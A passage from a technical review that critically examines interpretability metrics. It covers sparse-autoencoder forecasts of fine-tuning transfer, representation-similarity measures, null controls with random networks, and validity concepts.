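| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.78 | about 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

When Qwen was fine-tuned on other data instead, STS_ICL correlated with the changes at 0.77 for code and 0.71 for health conversations. These are good results for a score that needs no training run, but they are much less certain than they look.

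Engineering fell furthest in all three models, by 12.0, 9.8 and 9.3 percentage points. In Gemma, the next largest change was only 3.7 points. The Pearson correlation used here gives great weight to such an outlier, so any score that is high for engineering will do well. For Llama and Gemma, a score that only singles out engineering matches or beats both versions of STS. Only the Qwen results clearly depend on predicting something about the other subjects. A rank correlation would be much less sensitive to one extreme subject.

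The number of subjects is also small. Of the 14 available, Zhang and colleagues used only those with the largest and smallest changes, apparently four of each. With eight points, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.95. The published standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03 don't reflect this uncertainty, because they come from repeating the experiment on the same subjects. The small sample also makes some of the finer comparisons hard to trust. For example, Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparser autoencoders give better forecasts because the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.65 as the average number of active features rose from 13 to 109, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

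Selecting only the extreme subjects also inflates the correlation, though probably not by much here. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, Llama's correlation of 0.81 on the eight extreme subjects corresponds to about 0.75 on all 14. The larger problem is that the selection depends on the outcome, so someone making a real forecast couldn't select subjects this way.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't forecast whether performance will rise or fall. They argue that the size of the change is still useful to know because accuracy fell in nearly every subject. That is true of LIMO, but someone choosing training data usually wants to know which subjects will benefit.

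It is also unclear what the falls mean. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy on a separate maths test from 74.7% to 81.3% but lowered it on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro by 2.9 points, so Qwen is very unlikely to have become worse at maths in general. Perhaps the long solutions in LIMO changed how it writes its answers, and this hurt most in subjects such as engineering, physics and chemistry, where questions often need calculation. In that case, STS may work by detecting text that resembles worked calculations, and the falls would have little to do with lost knowledge. Checking how long the answers were and how many were unfinished would help settle this.

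### What the score has to beat

Zhang and colleagues compared STS with several alternatives on Qwen. STS had a correlation of 0.79 with the changes. The correlation was 0.03 for a probe trained to predict the changes from the model's raw activations, 0.08 for one that used all the autoencoder's features, and 0.11 for the similarity between each subject's activations and those on the maths data. Selecting the features that shift therefore seems to matter. But the probe was a weak baseline because it had thousands of inputs and at most 14 subjects to learn from, so it might have failed even if the activations contained everything it needed.

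A stronger alternative was the similarity between the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model, at 0.61. With so few subjects, we can't be confident that STS, at 0.79, is better. STS still has the practical advantage of not needing the fine-tuned model.

Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with perplexity, though adding one would have taken little extra work. They could have measured the original model's perplexity on the correct answers in each subject, and how much it changes when LIMO examples are in the prompt. Perplexity often ranked models wrongly in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, but it might work well for ranking subjects for a single model, which is the task here. Other simple candidates are the average length of a subject's questions and the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If one of these did as well as STS, the features would still help to explain the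 forecast, but making it would not require an autoencoder.

*TuneAhead* (2026), another method for predicting the result of fine-tuning early, uses a much cruder internal measure as one of its inputs. It counts the share of activations in a hidden layer that are close to zero and averages this over T steps:

sparsity = (1/T) × Σ (share of units with |activation| < ε at step t)

The reasoning is that a narrow, repetitive dataset activates only a small part of the network, which may explain why some datasets transfer poorly despite low training loss. A single number per layer can describe how much of the network a dataset activates, but it can't show which other subjects the dataset will affect.

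### Where the forecast failed

Zhang and colleagues also tried STS on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. They trained Qwen this way on maths problems and calculated the score as before, using correct solutions as the worked examples. This time the score correlated weakly with the changes in performance.

To find out which step of the method had failed, they replaced the predicted list of 100 features with the ones that reinforcement learning had changed most. The correlation became strong. The predicted list also overlapped much less with the real one than it had for fine-tuning. So the first step, predicting the features, had failed, probably because the model learns from its own attempts, which the correct solutions in the prompt represent poorly. Finding the real features requires training the model first, so the score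 then saves only the work of testing it on other subjects.

They used the score to choose extra data to mix into LIMO to protect other subjects. They added 220 examples from engineering and law, the subjects with Qwen's largest and smallest drops, in proportion to their STS values. The model then performed about equally well in both subjects and scored 80.1% on the separate maths test, compared with 81.3% without the extra data. More engineering data helped engineering considerably, while more law data hardly helped law. The result is sensible, but it covers only one pair of subjects, chosen because their drops were already known.

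### Forecasting which features survive

An accurate forecast can be about something unimportant. Borobia and colleagues tried to predict which of a model's features would survive pruning. They trained one autoencoder on the intact model and another on the pruned one, and counted a feature as surviving if the two autoencoders had closely matching directions for it. Rarely active features survived far more often. When they removed the 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights with the smallest magnitudes, 76.0% of the least frequently active fifth of features survived, but only 14.6% of the most frequently active fifth did. A feature's firing frequency and the share of weights removed together predicted survival with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.80.

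Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys general features and spares specialised ones, but this pattern could also come from how the autoencoders were trained. Both autoencoders seem to have started from the same random seed, so each feature began with the same direction in both. A feature that rarely fires receives few updates and stays near its starting point, so it would appear to survive whatever happened to the model. This would also explain why 50% to 80% of features matched after light pruning, while under 4% matched between autoencoders trained from different seeds on the same model. Training the two autoencoders from different seeds would show how much of the pattern remains.

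Borobia and colleagues then removed single features to test whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's output. They found almost no difference in Gemma 3 1B, where the average change in the output distribution was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched ones. They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance, but their procedure may have hidden a difference. To remove a feature, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature. The reconstruction left about 37% of the variance unexplained, so it would change the output a lot even with every feature in place. This change is the same for both groups and could easily hide the effect of a single feature. Subtracting the effect of the full reconstruction would fix this.

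### Distances between whole networks

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) applied the same kind of test to measures that compare two networks as a whole. They asked whether networks that are further apart by such a measure also differ more in what they can do. They studied three main measures, each computed from the activations of two layers, A and B, on the same inputs.

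- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) records how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, once for each layer, and compares the two tables. The linear version of the distance is 1 − ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖).
- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) matches combinations of units across the two layers, as in the SVCCA method that Saphra and Lopez used. The projection-weighted version (PWCCA) gives more weight to combinations that account for more of the original activations.
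- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures what is left: the minimum of ‖B − RA‖² over all rotations R, with reflections allowed.

The measures differ in their sensitivity to weak directions. Suppose two layers have the same two directions, with strengths of 10 and 1 in one layer and 10 and 3 in the other. The CCA distance is 0, because correlations ignore strength. The CKA distance is 0.003, because CKA depends on fourth powers of the strengths, so the strong direction dominates. After the usual scaling, the Procrustes distance is 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 2.

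PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA had the opposite problem of being too insensitive. Ding and colleagues deleted the weakest directions from BERT's last layer, step by step, and checked when the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. With CKA, this happened only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, a probe's accuracy on sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

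For a more systematic test, they used the best-performing network or layer in each set as a reference. Across the rest of the set, they then calculated the rank correlation between distance from the reference and shortfall in performance relative to it.

| What varies | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
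| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In the first three rows, where the changes are drastic, distances follow probing accuracy well. The last three rows are closer to a test of transfer. Ding and colleagues used models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on sentence pairs unlike their training data. In the fourth row, the two sentences share the same words but the second doesn't follow from the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across 100 models that differed only in their fine-tuning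 seed.

The correlations of about 0.5 in that row are impressive because Ding and colleagues measured the distances on ordinary sentences, without any of the misleading pairs. But the reference was the model that did best on those pairs, which can be identified only by testing all the models on them. A distance also doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than the reference. It can rank the other models only because the reference is already the best one, so it has much the same limitation as STS.

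The correlations in the last two rows may be low because accuracy on those tests varied less between models, which left less to predict, and because the models differed in two seeds at once. No distance measure should be expected to match performance perfectly, either. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that similar representations are sufficient for similar function but not necessary. Two networks can arrange the same information differently and do equally well, in which case a large distance accurately describes how their representations differ but wrongly predicts a difference in performance.

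### Newer distances on the same tests

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved on the hardest of these results by comparing several layers at once. They turn each layer's table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk between those inputs. They then multiply the tables of several layers together and use CKA to compare the products for two networks. A pair of inputs scores highly in the product if a walk can connect them by taking one step per layer, each between inputs that are similar in that layer. This is meant to bring out structure that the layers share.

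Their measure, AD-CKA, reached rank correlations of 0.41 on the antonym test and 0.20 on the number test, compared with 0.24 and 0.12 for the best older measures. (The headings for two kinds of rank correlation appear to be swapped in their table, judging by the older scores it repeats.) This is a clear improvement, though a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the ranks.

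They also used *ReSi*, a larger benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) that covers 24 measures. One of its tests uses ten models that differ only in their training seed to check whether the distance between two models correlates with the difference in their accuracy. For BERT on film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.43 for AD-CKA, −0.06 for CKA, −0.14 for Procrustes and −0.33 for PWCCA. For SmolLM2, a larger and more recent language model, the order was similar but the gaps were smaller, with correlations of 0.58 for AD-CKA, 0.48 for CKA and 0.46 for Procrustes.

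Ten models make 45 pairs, but these are far from independent. With so many measures compared, a few will score well by luck. Khandaita and Gerken also used different layers for different tests. Layers spread across the network worked best for differences in accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for differences in individual predictions. Unless they fixed these choices before seeing the results, AD-CKA had an advantage over measures that use only the last layer. Even so, it wasn't the best on every test. On individual predictions by BERT, it scored 0.40, while a simple measure of whether inputs keep the same nearest neighbours scored 0.56.

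Klabunde and colleagues point out a further difficulty with tests of this kind. Two models may make different predictions because their internal representations differ, or only because the final classifiers applied to those representations differ. The distance between representations can't be expected to reflect differences between the classifiers.

A researcher could test TX-Ray's neuron distances the same way. These distances compare each neuron with itself, so the networks must all start with the same neurons. The 100 public BERT models meet this condition because they share one pretrained starting point. The researcher could compute each model's average Hellinger distance from the pretrained model on ordinary sentences, then check whether it predicts accuracy on the misleading pairs better than the model's loss on those ordinary sentences does.

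## What does a good score prove about an explanation method?

A new measure of transfer adds nothing if it always agrees with perplexity, but if the two disagree, the comparison alone can't show which is wrong. Both problems apply to Rethmeier and colleagues' claim that TX-Ray's measures coincide with perplexity and also complement it. High scores of other kinds are also hard to interpret, because untrained networks and random features can sometimes get nearly the same scores.

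### Agreement, disagreement and outside evidence

A disagreement between two measures can be informative if there is a third fact to check them against. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compares two kinds of graph that predict how removing one feature changes the features at the next layer. The features come from TopK sparse autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero. The standard graph assumes that the same k features stay selected, while Li's version predicts the new scores and selects the top k again. With a pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

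But when Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model, the new graph was worse than the old one at predicting how the model's preference for the right verb form would change. This happened because features entering or leaving the selection change the reconstructed activations more than the intervention changes the real ones. Li could rerun the model and record the true change in both quantities, so we know that neither evaluation was wrong. The new graph describes the autoencoder better but, at least on this task, the model worse. A researcher could settle a conflict between perplexity and a neuron-level measure similarly by checking both against an F1 score after fine-tuning or the effect of an ablation.

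Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly to check whether a test measures it. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a test should correlate with other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) but not too strongly with tests of different traits (discriminant validity). Psychologists also say a test has incremental validity if it improves on the predictions people could make without it.

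To have convergent validity, a transfer measure must agree with measures that have different weaknesses. If neuron distances, probes with control tasks and ablations all rank ten fine-tuned models in the same order by how much grammar each model lost, the same error is unlikely to have affected all three methods. Agreement between two distances computed from the same activations on the same text is much weaker evidence, because a badly chosen text would distort both.

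To check discriminant validity, Campbell and Fiske measured several traits by several methods. A researcher could estimate how much grammar and how much topic knowledge each of 30 fine-tuned models lost, once from neuron distances and once from drops in probing accuracy. The two estimates of grammar loss should correlate more strongly with each other than the neuron-based estimates of grammar and topic loss do. Suppose the neuron-based estimate of grammar loss correlates at 0.3 with the probe-based one but at 0.9 with the neuron-based estimate of topic loss. Then it mostly reflects how much the network changed overall, and calling it a measure of grammar loss would be a mistake.

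Incremental validity shows most clearly why close agreement with perplexity can be a drawback. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of perplexity and the new measure with some later outcome, such as F1 after fine-tuning, and let r₁₂ be their correlation with each other. (Perplexity enters with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.) The best linear combination of the two accounts for this share of the outcome's variance:

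R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose perplexity and a new measure each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, so that either alone accounts for 36% of the variance. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, the two together account for 38%, so the new measure adds almost nothing. If it is 0.2, they account for 60%. The new measure is equally accurate by itself in both cases, but far more useful when it is less correlated with perplexity. Estimating such correlations takes dozens of models.

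### What the usual statistics reward

Researchers sometimes test a circuit-finding method by checking how well it picks out the connections, or edges, of a circuit that people worked out by hand, which they treat as the right answer. They score the method by the area under the ROC curve. A high area is easy to misread because nearly all the candidate edges lie outside the circuit.

Suppose that 10 of 1,010 edges belong to the circuit, and that a method finds 9 of them at a false positive rate of 5%. The method also reports 50 of the 1,000 other edges, so only 9 of the 59 edges it reports are right. Its precision is 15% and its F1 score is 0.26, even though any ROC curve through a point with these rates has a seemingly good area of at least 0.855. To reach a precision of 50% with the same 9 edges, the method would need a false positive rate of 0.9%.

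The number that matters depends on how the reported edges will be used. Cutting the candidates from 1,010 to 59 saves a lot of work for a researcher who plans to ablate every reported edge, but if the 59 edges are themselves the explanation, 85% of it is wrong. Both statistics are only as reliable as the circuit used as the correct answer, and Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the method of ablation.

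For sparse autoencoders, a common statistic is the added cross-entropy, the increase in the model's loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, divide this by the increase from replacing the activations with zeros:

relative damage = (L_reconstruction − L) / (L_zeros − L)

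Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats normally, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The reconstruction does about 6% (0.5/9.0) as much damage as zeros, but it still raises perplexity from 20 to 33. Zeros do so much damage that a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Even a perfect score would only show that the reconstruction preserves the information behind the model's predictions. A network that copied the activations unchanged wouldn't increase the model's cross-entropy, but it would explain nothing. Sparse autoencoders can't just copy because they can use only a few features at a time. Many researchers have assumed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well under this restriction only if it has found the model's real features.

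In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them. They gave four autoencoder designs the right number of features and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found close matches for 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

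In a more realistic version, the most common directions occurred up to about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all common ones. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of directions account for roughly 55% of all the activity, so an autoencoder can explain most of that 71% without finding the others. Explained variance therefore couldn't distinguish an autoencoder that found nearly half of the true directions from one that found less than a tenth.

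### Randomising the weights or the labels

A null control shows what score a method gets when there is nothing for it to find. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two such controls for saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision.

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. A map that explains what the network learned should change a lot. Maps made from plain gradients (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly) and from a method called GradCAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed however many layers they randomised. These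 maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a trained network.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. Both multiply the image by some form of gradient, and the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomised much of the network. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the sign of each pixel's importance, but when they included the sign, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The visible outline came from the image, so a person comparing the maps by eye would have missed how much the explanation had changed.

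For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing that helps it classify new images. Plain gradients again gave quite different maps for this network than for one trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as relevant.

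Rethmeier and colleagues could have run this second test on TX-Ray by fine-tuning their network on film reviews with shuffled sentiment labels. If this left about as many neurons without tokens as ordinary fine-tuning did (740), the neurons' loss of tokens would have little to do with learning sentiment.

A method can also fail a null control because of the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes this objection to the weight-randomisation test. Its experiments use images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that the network had learned to classify, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph of a single bird, the pixels that matter are largely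 the same as those that form outlines, so even a good map may resemble an edge detector's.

The objection seems right about what the test can show, but it doesn't fully defend guided backpropagation. The maps that barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights were still useless for debugging those networks. For a transfer measure, this means choosing texts on which learned and unlearned responses would differ. A neuron that fires on "superb" may detect praise or just that one word, and distinguishing the two requires reviews that express praise in other words.

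### Random transformers and random features

Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained models and of several randomised versions. Some versions had the models' weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and some of these kept the trained word embeddings.

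Heap and colleagues used automated interpretability to score 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model reads texts in which a feature is highly active and writes a description, such as "words related to economic development". It then gets new texts with certain tokens marked and judges from the description whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve for these judgements.

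In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers. A negative control, which gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, scored close to chance, so the scoring procedure can give low scores when there is no consistent pattern. Other common statistics, including explained variance, were often similar for the trained and random models. Added cross-entropy isn't useful for this comparison, because a random model's loss is very high with or without the autoencoder.

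Random networks do have features that are easy to describe, so the scores aren't wrong. A random network gives a word much the same vector each time it appears, and an autoencoder can turn that regularity into a feature. One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", and another on "papers". A description scores well if it predicts when a feature is active, and a feature that responds to a single word is about the easiest kind to predict.

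Heap and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t in its top examples. H is 0 if the feature is active only on "papers", and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight words. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed lower in the randomised ones. The negative control had high entropy but poor descriptions. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and good descriptions, meaning that the features responded to many different words in a pattern that the language model could describe.

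This result is useful for anyone choosing a measure, because neither number would have been enough alone. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores don't show autoencoders learning anything extra from trained models, not that they learn nothing extra. The effect also depends on model size. The random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers quite well.

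Korznikov and colleagues used a different null control. They kept the language model, Gemma 2 2B, fully trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder, which holds the features' directions, at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values, so the pattern each feature detects was random. In a third, they trained the decoder but kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

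| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Detectors fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs. For the editing score, the researchers move features from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

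Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. Their main comparison is with the version whose directions stay near their random start, but this restriction still leaves plenty of room to learn. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that was originally at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restricted autoencoder's description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training, may therefore reflect real features that it found imprecisely.

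The versions with fixed random parts did clearly worse on explained variance and editing. With random detectors, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7. So these tests can distinguish a trained autoencoder from a largely random one, although the random ones score higher than one would expect.

The case against sparse probing is stronger. Korznikov and colleagues took this test from SAEBench, a 2025 collection of autoencoder benchmarks. It picks the single feature whose activity differs most between two classes, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, and predicts the label from it. The fully trained autoencoder and the one with fixed random directions both scored 0.70. Random detectors scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will probably correlate with the concept by chance. Searching a network's neurons for the one most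 closely tied to sentiment carries the same risk.

### Testing against a distribution of random results

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent experiment on a BERT model with random weights, given 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the model's activity correlated with the sentences' sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

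Chance can explain the correlations. Testing 1,500 neurons at the 5% level should produce about 75 significant correlations even if no neuron has anything to do with sentiment. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.00003.

This correction doesn't remove the probe's success, because a random network does carry information about the words in a sentence, and some words predict sentiment. Beating chance is therefore a poor test of whether training taught the network anything. *The Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on B networks with random weights and comparing the results. The usual p-value for such a test is

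p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe gets 85% on a trained network, while 20 random networks average 72% and none gets above 75%. Then p is 1/21, or 0.048, which just passes the usual 5% threshold. Using random networks as the baseline instead of guessing changes the size of the effect more than its significance. The probe's score on the trained network is 35 points above the 50% expected from guessing, but only 13 points above the random networks' average.

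A network with random weights is the right comparison for a claim about everything that training taught a model, but not for a claim about fine-tuning. Almost any measure will show that a fine-tuned BERT differs from one with random weights. To find out whether a change in its neurons reflects learning about sentiment, one could compare it with the same pretrained model after the same number of updates on shuffled labels or unrelated text. *The Dead Salmons* lists several alternatives that need less compute, such as randomising a single block of the network or rotating the activations at the layer under study, and notes that some take at most one pass through the model.

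In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) show how a series of null controls can rule out specific errors. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M from three random seeds and called a feature stable if it had a close match in both of the other autoencoders. They then predicted stability from six statistics that require only one autoencoder, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.868, 0.863 and 0.708 when the autoencoders used 64, 128 and 256 features at a time.

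Shuffling the stability labels and repeating the analysis 1,000 times gave average areas of 0.500, 0.499 and 0.499. This makes it unlikely that the original scores came from a mistake in the evaluation. But nearly any real association, even a trivial one, would pass this control.

The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder, with an area of 0.816. This result could be trivial, since a feature in a crowded region might match one in another autoencoder only because many directions lie nearby. To test this, Lim and colleagues rotated the other autoencoder's directions at random, which preserves the distances between them but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, crowding predicted the best matches no better than chance, with an area of 0.501. They also checked that matching features were active on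 the same tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

Their results also illustrate incremental validity. Activation frequency, which earlier researchers had linked to stability, gave an area of 0.610 by itself. All six statistics together gave 0.869, so the new statistics add a lot. But adding frequency to crowding raised the area only from 0.816 to 0.818, so frequency adds almost nothing once crowding is known.

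None of these controls shows that a stable feature means anything. Single-word features like those Heap and colleagues found in random networks might well recur from seed to seed too. Repeating the experiment on an untrained Pythia would test this. Stability also depends on the autoencoder's settings. With the same language model, about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 features at a time, but only 3.4% were when it used 256.

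### Explanations that pass and are still wrong

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary neuron for which a false description could pass every control discussed so far. A model translates English into Spanish and has to choose the masculine or feminine form of "doctor". In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. If the neuron detects doctors, the model has a bias because it is inferring gender from a profession, but if the neuron detects men, the model doesn't have this bias.

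Several kinds of evidence would fit both descriptions equally well. An untrained network would have no such neuron, and shuffling the training labels would make it disappear. The neuron might turn up again in every new training run, and ablating it would change the translation. A sentence that breaks the pattern, such as one about a man who is not a doctor, would distinguish the two descriptions.

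Lee and colleagues propose that claims about a model's workings should meet three standards. They should be falsifiable, so that some test could prove them wrong. They should be reproducible, holding up across training runs and on new kinds of input. And they should be predictive, which means that they say in advance how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tried yet. Barez and colleagues cite this proposal as one of several recent calls for higher scientific standards in the field. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three:

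| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck is a model that has to base its output on concepts chosen by experts, and "attention" here refers to explanations based on which tokens a model attends to. These ratings are judgements about whole families of methods, but whether a claim can be refuted also depends on how precisely someone states it. For example, "This neuron has specialised in praise" is hard to refute. A more precise version, that the neuron will respond to praise containing none of the words on its list, is easy to test on a few hundred new reviews.

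*The Dead Salmons* calls the elimination of results that also occur in random networks "a low bar", for much the same reason as the doctor example suggests. A null control compares an explanation with the possibility that there is nothing to explain. It doesn't compare the explanation with its rivals. To make that second comparison precise, the paper treats an explanation e as a simpler model that has to answer questions about the network, and defines its error as

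L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. A question might be what the network would output if someone set a certain neuron to zero. The evidence singles out one explanation only if no other has an equally low error.

Suppose two neurons are both active on favourable reviews and silent on all others, and either one is enough to produce a positive label. Observing their activity alone can't distinguish between four explanations: only the first neuron produces the label, only the second does, either is enough, or both are necessary. Silencing the first neuron on a favourable review leaves the label positive, which rules out the two explanations that require that neuron. Silencing only the second neuron also leaves the label positive, which rules out the explanation that only the second produces it, so either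 neuron must be enough.

Two interventions were enough here because there were only four candidates. Real networks allow far more, and *The Dead Salmons* cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, since several may be equally simple. Asking fewer questions makes the problem worse, because the answer to an omitted question might have ruled out a rival explanation. When several explanations still fit the available evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For a fine-tuned network, this might mean reporting that the classifier relies on at least one of two neurons, without naming either as the place where it stores what it learned about sentiment.

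## Can explanation methods be tested on models whose workings are known?

When several explanations fit the evidence, nobody can tell which one a method should have found. Researchers can avoid this by testing the method on a case they built themselves, where they know the right answer. Some build artificial data, some compile a program into a network's weights, and some fine-tune an ordinary language model to follow a rule they chose. The right answer is clearest in the least realistic of these cases, and a method that does well in one can do badly in another.

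### Removing parts of artificial inputs

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine feature attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They used silhouettes of artificial birds assembled from six parts, such as beak, wings and tail, and a classifier that sorts them into 47 classes. To measure the true importance of the wings, the researchers erase them and record how much the classifier's output drops. They deliberately included birds with missing parts in the training images, so a bird without wings is not an unusual input. They also turned each bird's outline into a time series and built a table of examples with three numbers each.

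Their main score compares a method's importance values e with the true values g, both expressed as shares of a total:

similarity = Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

A perfect match scores 1. No method was best on all three kinds of data. On the silhouettes, two gradient-based methods had the highest similarity, 0.38. On the time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and records the output, scored highest at 0.52. On the tabular data, plain gradients reached 0.98, while most other methods scored between 0.56 and 0.64.

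The ranking also depends on which score is used. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses around one input, had the lowest similarity on the silhouettes (0.29) but the highest area under the ROC curve (0.93). The area measures how well a method separates important pixels from randomly drawn ones, many of which are background. LIME first divides the image into patches that separate the bird from the background, so it can get a high area without identifying which part of the bird matters.

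Gradients score almost perfectly largely because of how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of each number. In the table, they measure importance by lowering a number by one of 100 steps, and the effect of such a small change is almost exactly the gradient times the size of the step. Other methods measure importance differently. Suppose a model computes 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂, and the input is (0.2, 0.8). Lowering each number by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.005 and 0.0025, so the true shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Integrated gradients, as used here, compares each number with zero and gives contributions of 0.1 and 0.2, or shares of 1/3 and 2/3. The similarity is then only 0.67, although both calculations are correct. Even with artificial data, the right answer depends on which intervention the researchers choose to define it.

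### Writing a program into the weights

Attribution scores cover only the inputs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces models whose intermediate steps are also known. It turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes the value at each position separately, as the neurons in a layer do. The other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

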